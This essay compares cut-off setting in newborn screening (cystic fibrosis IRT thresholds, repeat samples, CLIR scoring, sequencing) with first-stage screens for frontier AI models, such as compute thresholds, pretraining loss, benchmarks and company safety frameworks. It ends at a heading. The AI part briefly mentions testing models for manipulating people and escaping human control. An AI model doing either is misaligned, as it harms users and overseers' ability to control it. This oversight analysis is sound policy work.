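In cystic fibrosis screening, a cut-off that works in winter may be too high in summer, because readings of the first marker, immunoreactive trypsinogen (IRT), change with the weather. They also change with each new batch of testing chemicals. *Cystic Fibrosis Screening Efficacy and Seasonal Variation in California* (Sciortino, Graham and colleagues, 2024) covers 7.4 million babies screened between 2007 and 2022. California uses fixed cut-offs, and the share of babies above them ranged from about 1.4 per cent in summer to 1.8 per cent in winter, probably because heat breaks down IRT while the blood samples are in transit. Of the 36 babies known to have cystic fibrosis despite an IRT below the cut-off, 30 were summer or autumn cases. In May 2017, the laboratories switched to a new test kit that gave lower readings. The state did not lower the cut-off straight away and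 missed two cases in the next two months.

One remedy is a *floating* cut-off, which flags a set percentage of each day's or week's babies whatever the readings are. McGarry and colleagues recommend it, citing an investigation in Colorado in which a cut-off at the 96th percentile would have caught seven of eight cases that a fixed one had missed. In a survey of 13 state laboratories, those with fixed cut-offs missed 3.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2.4 per cent for those with floating ones.

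Sciortino and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for California after they recalculated which babies various floating cut-offs would have flagged.

| Babies sent for DNA testing | Known cases missed for low IRT | Extra DNA tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those above California's fixed cut-offs | 36 | none |
| Top 1.6% each day | 58 | 8,413 |
| Top 1.6% each week | 43 | 3,173 fewer |
| Top 4% each day | 21 | 186,195 |
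| Top 4% each week | 20 | 174,707 |

Part of the better record of programmes with floating cut-offs may come from testing more babies. They often send 4 or 5 per cent for DNA testing, compared with 1.6 per cent in California. When the number of DNA tests was about the same, the daily floating cut-off did worse. A laboratory tests a small and varied group of babies each day, and if many of them happen to have high IRT, the cut-off rises for all of them. California has kept fixed cut-offs, but now checks each month what share of babies exceeds them. Its figures may understate how many cases floating cut-offs could find, because babies who passed the screen had no DNA test and some missed cases never reach the state's records.

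Neither approach allows for differences between babies. *Application of CLIR-Based Post-Analytical Tools to Dutch NBS Data* (Meijer, Maase and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CPT1 deficiency, a disorder of fat metabolism. In healthy babies, one marker for the disorder rises with age and two others fall, so a late heel prick can make a healthy baby's results resemble those of an ill one. Between 2018 and 2024 the Dutch programme referred 21 babies for the disorder, and 20 were false alarms. Adjusting only for age would have prevented 12 of those false alarms.

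A laboratory can also calculate a separate cut-off for each group of babies. *Propionyl Carnitine Metabolic Profile* describes an Italian laboratory that did this by birth weight, length of pregnancy and age at sampling, and set each cut-off at the 99.5th percentile. The size of the groups limits this method, because in a group of 500 babies the two or three highest readings determine the 99.5th percentile.

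### Borderline results and repeat samples

A laboratory can also ask for another blood spot before deciding whether to pass or refer a baby. In the invented example, about 8,000 babies have a level in the sixties, and only three of them are ill. Referring them all would cause about 8,000 false alarms, while missing the three ill babies counts as only 1,500. But suppose a repeat spot counts as a twentieth of a false alarm and clears 95 per cent of the healthy babies. The repeats would then count as 400 false alarms and lead to 400 actual ones, a total of 800. If they also caught all three ill babies, they would be worth doing.

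Unlike a second-tier test on the original card, a repeat sample can show whether a raised marker has gone back to normal. Stress at birth, for example, can raise a marker for a few days. Repeat samples delay the result, so they suit diseases that progress slowly better than those that can kill a baby within days.

Queensland, in Australia, uses repeat tests when screening for severe combined immunodeficiency, in which babies lack working immune cells. The screen counts small circles of DNA that form as T cells mature. If the count is low, the laboratory asks for a second blood spot, and it refers the baby for a direct count of immune cells only if the second result is also low. *Improving Severe Combined Immunodeficiency and Cystic Fibrosis Newborn Screening* (Shum, Pretorius and colleagues, 2026) reports that 79 of 40,558 babies had a low first count. One had the disease, seven had other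 T-cell problems that needed follow-up, and 71 were false alarms. The paper counts a baby as a false alarm even if the second spot was normal, which not every programme would do.

Some affected babies have results just below even the borderline zone. A *Case report* describes a child with cystic fibrosis and severe malnutrition whose screening result had been normal but very close to the cut-off. The doctors advised colleagues to test any child with suspicious symptoms, whatever the screening result.

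### Cystic fibrosis, step by step

Cystic fibrosis screening shows how a second-tier test changes the choice of cut-off. A child has the disease only if both copies of the *CFTR* gene, one from each parent, are faulty. A child with one faulty copy is a healthy carrier. Screening usually follows these steps.

1. The laboratory measures IRT in every baby's blood spot. It is typically high in babies with cystic fibrosis, but it can also be high in carriers, premature babies and babies who had a difficult birth.
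2. If IRT is above the cut-off, the laboratory tests the same spot for a set list, or *panel*, of disease-causing variants in *CFTR*.
3. If it finds no variant, the baby usually passes. If it finds one or two, many programmes refer the baby.
4. A clinic measures the salt in the baby's sweat, which is high in cystic fibrosis.

Shum and colleagues report that in one year in Queensland, 1,452 of 58,062 babies had IRT above a floating cut-off set at the 97.5th percentile. DNA testing reduced these to 180 positives. Of those, 13 had cystic fibrosis, 5 had an inconclusive diagnosis and 162 were carriers. The programme knew of one missed case.

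The DNA step spared more than 1,200 families a sweat test. It also let laboratories lower the IRT cut-off, as the decision rule would suggest, because a result above the cut-off now leads to another test on the same card instead of a call to the parents. Before DNA testing, laboratories had to ask for a second blood spot and measure IRT again. Some switched to DNA in the early 1990s and, with a lower cut-off, found more cases and found them sooner.

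But screening can now miss an affected baby at two stages. California missed 80 cases over the 15 years, 36 because IRT was too low and 44 at the DNA stage. The size of the panel matters a great deal at the DNA stage. Researchers have identified 1,085 variants that cause the disease, but some programmes used to look only for the most common, F508del. According to McGarry and colleagues, screening for F508del alone had a sensitivity of 56 to 90 per cent across studies. A standard panel of 23 variants was little better, at 47 to 93 per cent. Both did worse for Black, Hispanic, Asian and American Indian babies, because the panels were based mainly on studies of people with northern European or Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry.

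As a safety net, some programmes refer any baby with extremely high IRT even if the panel finds no variants. In Victoria, Australia, these referrals found 18 of 227 cases when the laboratory tested only for F508del. But the practice leads to many referrals for few diagnoses, and McGarry and colleagues think it unnecessary for programmes with a sufficiently broad panel.

They prefer to add a third test. When the panel finds one variant, the laboratory sequences the gene to look for another, and many programmes then refer only babies with two, which removes most carriers from the referrals. Programmes with this step had predictive values of 34 to 77 per cent, compared with Queensland's 10 per cent (counting the inconclusive diagnoses as true cases). A California study found that sequencing also raised detection among Asian, Black and Hispanic babies, from 17–79 per cent with panels to 83–100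 per cent. But sequencing can miss large deletions and variants deep inside the gene, and it cannot help a baby whose IRT was below the cut-off.

### Combining markers

A metabolic disease often disturbs several of the substances that mass spectrometry measures, and a cut-off on one marker ignores that pattern. Learning the pattern takes more cases than a single laboratory usually has, so a US-led project called Region 4 Stork pooled results from 154 laboratories in 49 countries. By 2012 it had data on 60 conditions from 12,721 affected people. Its software gives each baby a score for each disease. A marker adds to the score if it lies in the range typical of babies with that disease, and it adds more if that range barely overlaps with the healthy range.

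Marquardt and colleagues left out two diseases with poor markers and tried the software on 67 babies whose disease ordinary screening had missed. It picked out 59 of them. *Postanalytical tools improve performance of newborn screening by tandem mass spectrometry* applied the software to California's 2012 births. The false-positive rate could have fallen from 0.26 to 0.02 per cent, and the predictive value risen from 10 to more than 50 per cent. The software and some simple rules could have prevented about two-thirds of the false alarms, but preventing more would have taken laboratory tests that California did not routinely run.

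Those results come from reanalysing old data. Sweden has used the tools in practice, and *Expanded Screening of One Million Swedish Babies with R4S and CLIR* reports that 311 of 665 recalled babies had a disease. The predictive value rose from 41 per cent in the first year to 58 per cent later, but Sweden also introduced second-tier tests in those years, so the rise cannot be attributed to the software alone.

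Meijer and colleagues tested the project's successor, CLIR, on Dutch referrals from 2018 to 2024.

| Disorder | True cases | False alarms with Dutch cut-offs | False alarms with CLIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPT1 deficiency | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| GA-I | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Isovaleric acidaemia | 11 | 23 | 2 |

CLIR kept all the true cases, but the evidence for the first two disorders is very weak because there were only three cases, and CLIR's database already contained one Dutch case of CPT1 deficiency and two of GA-I, quite possibly the same babies. For a fourth disorder, maple syrup urine disease, CLIR cleared no false alarms. Valine, one of the disease's markers, was often high in healthy babies too, so including it added noise. The tools may also reduce sensitivity somewhat. In *A Comparative Effectiveness Study of Newborn Screening Methods*, CLIR would have cut the need for second-tier tests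 for four enzyme disorders by 66 to 95 per cent, depending on the laboratory method, but it might have missed two more babies with Fabry disease, one of the four.

Other researchers have used machine learning to sort babies who have already screened positive. In *Reducing False-Positive Results in Newborn Screening Using Machine Learning*, Peng, Tang and colleagues (2020) trained a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 2,777 positive results from California, of which only 235 were true cases. *Improving the second-tier classification of methylmalonic acidemia patients* reports that the model removed 45 per cent of the false alarms for methylmalonic acidaemia, another metabolic disorder. A simpler model can be enough. *Digital-Tier Strategy Improves Newborn Screening for Glutaric Aciduria Type 1* reports that logistic regression, a standard statistical method,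 removed about 94 per cent of false alarms for GA-I using only two markers, without missing a case in the study's data.

*Improving newborn screening accuracy through genome sequencing, targeted metabolomics, and machine learning* (Xie, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of rechecking the same 119 babies, whom California had recorded as positive for one of four groups of metabolic disorders.

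| Second test | True cases kept (of 35) | False alarms cleared (of 84) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning on the original results | 33 | 41 |
| Machine learning on a new test of 121 substances | 35 | 57 |
| Genome sequencing | 31 | 83 |

The perfect score in the second row is limited evidence of the model's sensitivity, because the researchers set the model to keep every true case and then counted how many false alarms it cleared. Even if they had not, 35 out of 35 would be compatible with a true sensitivity of about 90 per cent.

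Combining the last two tests would still mean a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. A laboratory that cleared a baby only when both tests were negative would catch all 35 cases but clear at most 57 false alarms, no more than the chemical test clears alone. If one negative result were enough, the laboratory would clear at least 83 false alarms but miss the same four cases as sequencing.

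Xie and colleagues also found a reason why some false alarms are hard to eliminate. Of 29 false alarms for a disorder called VLCADD, 15 were in babies with one altered copy of the relevant gene. Their marker levels lay between those of ill babies and those of other healthy babies. The overlap is therefore partly biological, and a more precise instrument would not remove it.

### Sequencing every baby

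Sequencing clears false alarms well, but it did worse than mass spectrometry, an older and simpler method, when Adhikari and colleagues tested it as a first screen for metabolic disorders. They used stored blood spots from nearly all the babies with these disorders among 4.5 million California births. They sequenced the *exome*, the part of the genome that codes for proteins, and looked for suspicious variants in 78 genes. Sequencing had a sensitivity of 88 per cent and a specificity of 98.4 per cent, compared with 99.0 and 99.8 per cent for mass spectrometry.

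In a state with half a million births a year, sequencing would raise about 8,000 false alarms, compared with 1,362 from mass spectrometry in 2015. Counting only variants that databases already listed as harmful raised specificity to 99.4 per cent but cut sensitivity to 55 per cent. Loosening the criteria would not have detected the missed cases either, because those babies did not have two suspicious variants in the relevant gene. Geneticists cannot yet recognise every harmful variant or always tell that a rare one is harmless. Mass spectrometry avoids both problems because it measures the chemical disturbance itself.

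The same sequencing was more useful as a second test. For six disorders, it would have cleared 154 of 240 false alarms, but it would also have wrongly cleared 10 affected babies. A smaller Chinese study, *NeoSeq* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), had worse results with a gene panel, which identified only 20 of 36 babies with confirmed metabolic disorders.

Sequencing may do better for diseases with well-understood genes. Shum and colleagues sequenced selected genes in 3,025 Queensland babies to screen for cystic fibrosis, severe combined immunodeficiency and spinal muscular atrophy. They found one baby with cystic fibrosis, whom the IRT test had missed, and one with spinal muscular atrophy. Sequencing raised no false alarms, while the standard tests wrongly flagged two babies for immunodeficiency. The standard method for cystic fibrosis also raised no false alarms among these babies, although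 its record in the wider population would predict about eight. Two true cases are too few to establish the sensitivity of sequencing, and the lead author works for the company whose software the laboratory used. Results took 7 to 10 days, while US programmes aim to finish all testing by a baby's seventh day.

### Should cut-offs differ between states?

US states that screen for cystic fibrosis by measuring the same marker, IRT, set very different cut-offs. Fixed cut-offs range from 50 to 100 nanograms per millilitre. Floating ones range from the 95th to the 98.8th percentile, so one state sends 5 per cent of babies for DNA testing and another sends 1.2 per cent. False-positive rates and cut-offs also vary for other diseases and in other countries. Marquardt and colleagues found false-positive rates for mass spectrometry between 0.03 and 5.99 per cent at 68 sites in their international project,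 and *Optimizing the Phenylalanine Cut-Off Value in a Newborn Screening Program* notes that cut-offs for phenylketonuria vary widely across Europe.

Some of this variation is justified. Test kits, climates and populations differ, so the same reading can imply a different chance of disease in two states, and under the decision rule they should use different cut-offs. A false alarm can also do more harm in one state than in another, for instance if the nearest clinic is hours away. The National Academies also credit state control with some useful experiments. Iowa sped up its screening by using couriers and opening its laboratory every day of the year, and Massachusetts screened for 20 additional disorders in an optional pilot.

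The differences in DNA panels are much harder to justify. Some programmes test for a single *CFTR* variant and others for hundreds, so a baby with two rare variants may pass in one state and get early treatment in another. States with more racially and ethnically diverse populations detect a smaller share of their cases. About 11 per cent of people with cystic fibrosis are diagnosed late, and Black, Hispanic and mixed-race people are overrepresented among them. A missed case does as much harm in one state as in another. States can also use another state's sequencing laboratory instead of running their own, as North Carolina does by sending samples to Wisconsin.

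McGarry and colleagues would require every state to achieve the same result but leave each some choice of method. Their goal of finding 95 per cent of cases applies within each major ancestral group as well as overall. They did not consider what this would cost, and their recommendations rest on expert consensus because good studies were scarce. Checking which states had met the goal would be difficult because reporting to the national database is voluntary, and for many measures only 19 of the 56 programmes supplied data in 2022.

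## Cheap screens for frontier AI models

No single measurement tracks an AI model's danger as closely as phenylalanine tracks PKU, so developers and regulators have tried several substitutes. Regulators mostly use the amount of computation used to train a model, because the developer knows it before anyone tests the model. Researchers and companies use scores on automated tests, or check whether a new model is more capable than an older one that has already had a full evaluation.

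### Training compute as a filter

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. About a thousand of these chips would need a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

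The United States set a higher threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their red-teaming results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also uses 10²⁶.

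Heim and Koessler think compute is the best measure available for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so precautions can start early. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design or data. It is hard to game, since a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will usually get a weaker model. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that computing alone cost about $7 million for a training run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶.

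They also call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting text, which tends to bring more abilities, which tend to bring more risk, but each link is loose. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and compute affected risk only through this chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. The last link is especially loose because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

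Heim and Koessler conclude that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and easier to reverse its consequences should be. A regulator can reasonably require a developer whose model crosses a compute threshold to notify the government and test the model. The test results, rather than the amount of compute, should determine which safeguards the model needs. A regulator may ask for some precautions straight away, such as protection against theft, but should let the developer drop them if they prove unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks the concentration of a contaminant before it pays for a full ecological risk assessment.

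### Frontier models below the line

A filter of this kind works only if the dangerous models are above the threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that they are. Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

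So a line at 10²⁶ would have passed some of the most capable models in the world without further testing. Not all of them had dangerous capabilities, so not all were missed cases, but a screen should flag models at the frontier. This is a practical problem in California, where some duties under SB 53, such as publishing a report when a new model comes out, apply only to models above 10²⁶. The state may come to rely less on the line. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an official report has recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout a model's development.

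The disclosure does less to undermine the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, because a model can use less than 10²⁶ and still be well above it. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶, so some may not be far above the EU threshold. A reply to the post points out that "most" is consistent with the strongest Claude models having used more than 10²⁶.

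Better algorithms make any fixed compute threshold steadily less effective. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), a model that took 10²⁵ operations in one year would take about 10²⁴ two years later, and the EU would no longer flag it. Lowering the threshold would catch such models, but it would also cover more and more small developers as computing gets cheaper. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has made that complaint about a proposed US threshold of 10²⁵. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports the argument that this is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations used for leading models. Kaplan's statement, four days after Sacks's remarks, suggests that the gap is less than 10 times for most Claude models.

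A compute threshold also depends on which operations are counted. Developers first *pretrain* a model to predict text, then improve it in other ways, including *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining, since later training usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of. That advice now looks out of date. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of overall capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The EU's guidance and California's law both count later training. That closes one loophole but does not fix the 10²⁶ threshold, because according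 to backslashN, Anthropic's figure already includes later training.

Heim and Koessler expected compute to gradually become a worse guide, and recommended that regulators update the threshold and combine it with other measures. Later events support that advice. Regulators can still use compute to rule out the huge number of small models that nobody needs to examine, but they would have to set the threshold far enough below the frontier to allow for several years of better algorithms.

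### How well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure one step further along the chain, *pretraining loss*, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives probability *p* to the word (or part of a word) that actually comes next, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, and the pretraining loss is the average over a long text. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

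Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a loss threshold avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all, so by this measure GPT-4o and o3 would be nearly the same model. According to Lorica, Anthropic fears that a limit on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

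In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such a limit but think other limits would work better. They list four difficulties that Pachocki had already acknowledged: companies' figures are hard to compare, the measure isn't tied to tests that anyone could act on, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. They add that developers could game the measure, for example with a very capable model that does without the letter Z. Such a model would presumably be bad at predicting ordinary text, so its loss would be high despite its capabilities.

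Pachocki's proposal also differs from a screen in what happens after a positive result. Developers would agree not to go past a given loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI, and a model at the limit would not go on to a full evaluation that might clear it. Heim and Koessler's rule would count against attaching so heavy a consequence to such a crude measure, though Pachocki would combine loss with other measurements.

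### Benchmark scores

A benchmark tests the finished model, so its scores reflect any capabilities that reinforcement learning has added. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for a benchmark screen. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre commissioned the study from an outside expert, but the study is not Commission policy.

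Vanschoren's Tier 1 tests every general-purpose model with fairly cheap benchmarks of general ability and quick tests for two dangers, manipulating people and escaping human control. The quick tests might use simulated conversations. A model that scores below a minimum level and shows no warning signs is generally exempt from further testing. The rest go on to Tier 2, a more demanding set of benchmarks for particular risks, such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Models for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, go to Tier 2 whatever they score.

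Tier 2 still consists largely of benchmarks, so it is more like a second test on the same blood spot than a diagnostic test on a new specimen. Vanschoren considers red-teaming by human experts indispensable as well.

The study proposes no figure for the cut-off, leaving that to a group of experts from several disciplines, and suggests that the authorities update the benchmarks and thresholds every six months. This is sensible because a fixed number would soon be out of date, but the experts would have little evidence for choosing a cut-off. The decision rule for newborn screening requires an estimate of how likely a baby right at the cut-off is to have the disease, and nobody can yet estimate how likely a model with a particular benchmark score is to be dangerous.

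Tier 1 also has a gap that follows from Vanschoren's own argument. Vanschoren warns that a model with unremarkable general ability may still be able to help with a cyberattack or a nuclear attack, and that general benchmarks often fail to measure this. Yet Tier 1 tests directly only for manipulation and loss of control. A model with mediocre general scores and unusual skill in biology could pass it, unless its developer intended it for a sensitive use. Adding short biology and hacking tests to Tier 1 would narrow the gap at little cost.

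Any screen with several benchmarks needs a rule for combining them. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for company safety policies with a strict rule. The template lists benchmarks with a score for each, and a model avoids intensive evaluation only if it stays below every one of those scores. A single high score is enough to flag it. If the tests err independently, then under this rule

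overall sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *Se*₁) × (1 − *Se*₂)

overall specificity = *Sp*₁ × *Sp*₂

This is the reverse of two-stage testing, where a baby is flagged only after failing both tests. The choice of rule makes a large difference for two invented benchmarks, each with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent.

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
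| One benchmark alone | 80% | 90% |
| Flag if either score is high | 96% | 81% |
| Flag only if both scores are high | 64% | 99% |

With five such benchmarks, METR's rule would flag nearly every dangerous model but pass only 59 per cent of the harmless ones. Results on real benchmarks tend to be correlated, so adding more benchmarks would change both rates less than this. The strict rule makes sense for a first stage if missing a dangerous model is much worse than running an unnecessary evaluation.

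The screen stops saving work once ordinary new models exceed at least one of the listed scores, because it then flags every model. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, warns that this is a general problem. Companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities stay below some limit, and fewer benchmarks are now hard enough to show that. The essay suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved yet. That would leave some room for scores to rise, but a model's failure to prove a new theorem would be weak evidence about its skill in a biology laboratory.

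### Comparison with a model already judged safe

A developer can use an earlier model as the cut-off instead of choosing a score. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, describes comparing a new model with ones already judged safe. If an older model went through a full evaluation and the new one is no more capable in the relevant areas, repeating the evaluation should add little. A full evaluation can be very expensive. The Forum's example of a "threat simulation" is an uplift study in which beginners carry out the core steps of a stand-in for a biological attack.

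The EU has adopted a version of this idea. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code normally expects outside evaluators to test a model that poses systemic risk, but it makes an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference is typically a model that has been through the full risk assessment with acceptable results, and the company must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model has to meet three conditions:

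- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

A company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model could be exempt from an outside evaluation for biological weapons and still need one for cyberattacks.

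The benchmark condition is METR's rule with the older model's scores as the cut-offs, and the margin of error greatly affects how likely a model is to pass. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the older one, and the company compares them on ten benchmarks. The new model will score higher on about half of them by chance. If the results were independent, its chance of passing, by scoring no higher on any of the ten, would be about 1 in 1,000. An allowance of two standard errors on each benchmark would raise its chance of passing to about 79 per cent, but it would also allow some slightly more capable models to pass.

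Small allowances could add up if each exempt model became the reference for the next. If five exempt models in a row each scored 2 points higher than the one before, the fifth would score 10 points above the last fully tested model. A company can avoid this by always comparing new models with one that was fully tested. But if the full evaluation missed a dangerous ability in that model, the same ability could go unnoticed in every later model exempted by the comparison.

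Under the AI Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it is at least as capable as the leading models of its time. This resembles the floating cut-offs in cystic fibrosis screening, which flag babies whose test results are in the top few per cent. Such a cut-off adjusts as models improve, so nobody has to keep revising a number. But dangerous abilities can spread from the leading models to many others. A model that needed close attention last year could fall out of the top group this year and still be just as dangerous.

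### First-stage tests in company policies

Several of the largest developers have safety policies that divide testing into a cheap stage and an expensive one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) makes the division most explicitly, distinguishing "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives". Scalable evaluations are automated tests that OpenAI can run often, on many versions of a model. Each has an *indicator*, a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Deep dives, which include expert red-teaming and laboratory trials, check whether the automated result is right. An internal group of safety advisers reviews the results and can ask for a deep dive before it decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

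Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, sets capability thresholds called "critical capability levels". Below each one is an *alert threshold*, which a model should reach before the critical level. When a model sets off an alert, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. In the 2024 version, the company aimed to test models each time their "effective compute" had grown sixfold, and after every three months of further training. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a model with twice the compute and algorithms three times as efficient has six times as much.

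Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, testing began with a "preliminary assessment" of whether a model was notably more capable than the last one to have a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if effective compute had grown at least fourfold, as judged by automated tests in risky fields, or if six months' worth of further training and better elicitation had accumulated. The time limit was a useful safeguard because a model would get full testing even if the automated tests detected nothing. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with one that centres on regular risk reports.

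The company has also begun to track overall capability with a single number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, traces this to Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The index uses *item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing. In its usual form, a model with ability θ has a probability of

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

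of succeeding at a task of difficulty *b*, where *a* describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If ability and difficulty are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. Because the method places every benchmark on the same scale, it can score models that took different tests, and an old benchmark that has become too easy can give way to a harder one. That makes the index a convenient way to notice an unusually large advance. As a screen for one particular danger it has the same weakness as Vanschoren's Tier 1, since a model's average says little about an isolated skill.

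Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 also starts with general ability. The company tests its most advanced models for "leading indicators", such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and the ability to plan and use tools. It runs these tests during pretraining, afterwards and again before release. A model that does well enough goes on to a deeper assessment of specific dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Testing during pretraining lets Microsoft pause and add safeguards before the model is finished.

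### How the cut-offs are justified

Some of these cut-offs rest on the judgement of experts, some on a comparison with past models and some on a deliberate safety margin.

| Screen | Who sets the cut-off | Main justification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU compute line (10²⁵) | Legislators | Only a handful of models were above it in mid-2024 |
| Former US compute line (10²⁶) | The president | Above every known model, to catch future ones |
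| Vanschoren's Tier 1 | An expert group | Expert judgement, with regular updates |
| "Similarly safe" exemption | The developer, by choosing a reference model | An earlier model's full evaluation |
| OpenAI's indicators | The developer | Judgement about which score suggests danger |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | The developer | A margin below the critical level |
| Anthropic's 2024 assessment | The developer | Distance from the last fully tested model |
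| Microsoft's leading indicators | The developer | Judgement that general ability precedes dangerous skills |

A comparison with a past model is the easiest justification for an outsider to check, since it requires only two sets of scores and a record of the earlier evaluation. But it doesn't show how much more capable a model could become before it was dangerous. Experts can judge this, but outsiders can't see how many false alarms the experts would accept to avoid one missed case. OpenAI, for example, could publish its indicators without anyone being able to tell whether they were cautious.

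Under the company policies, the developer also chooses the cut-off for its own models. This tempts it to set a lenient one, because it saves weeks of testing whenever a model passes. Vanschoren proposes that an outside body set the cut-offs, which would remove that temptation, but the body would need access to the companies' test results to set them well.

A safety margin has the clearest logic. The first test only has to flag a model early enough for the company to finish a full evaluation and add any safeguards before the model becomes dangerous, so it does not have to measure danger at all. Newborn screening laboratories do something similar when they lower the cut-off for immunoreactive trypsinogen because a DNA test will follow. On this view, a crude set of multiple-choice questions is good enough for the first stage as long as the cut-off is low.

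How low depends on how fast models improve. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Suppose that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, that a company runs its first-stage test every three months, and that a full evaluation and new safeguards take another two. A model just under the alert level could then go on improving for five months before the company was ready. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, the alert level should be

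40 hours ÷ 2^(5 ÷ *d*)

Vanschoren cites METR's earlier finding that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate the alert level should be about 24 hours. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which lowers the alert level to about 15 hours. If a company kept the 24-hour alert and its best model scored just below it, the company's models would reach 40 hours in about two and a half months, half the time the company needed. These figures also assume that the test is accurate. If poor elicitation halved the measured time horizons, the alert level would have to be about 8 hours.

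Critics of safety margins object that progress is not this smooth. Companies release models at intervals, and a single new model or training method can cover the whole margin at once. The move from GPT-4o to o3 was such a jump, yet a screen based on pretraining loss would have shown almost no change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate of its capabilities index nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important.

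Pretraining itself has sped up even more abruptly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A margin of 0.05 would last more than two years at the old rate but less than four months at the new one. Someone setting the margin in 2025 could not have predicted this change from the trend.

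The objection has partial answers. Heim and Koessler note that some jumps are only apparent, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can show a sudden jump when the underlying ability rose steadily. A finer scale would reveal the rise earlier. A company can also test a model repeatedly during training, as Microsoft does, to measure several small steps instead of one large one. This helps when a jump builds up over weeks of training, but it is less useful when the jump comes after release, when a user gives the model better tools or instructions.

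A cautious developer would therefore base the margin on the largest jump between any two successive models, plus some allowance for a larger one, rather than on the average rate of progress. With jumps as large as those of the past two years, the alert level would be well below the abilities of current frontier models. Almost every new frontier model would go straight to full evaluation, and the screening test would be useful mainly to exempt smaller and older models.

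## What counts as confirmation

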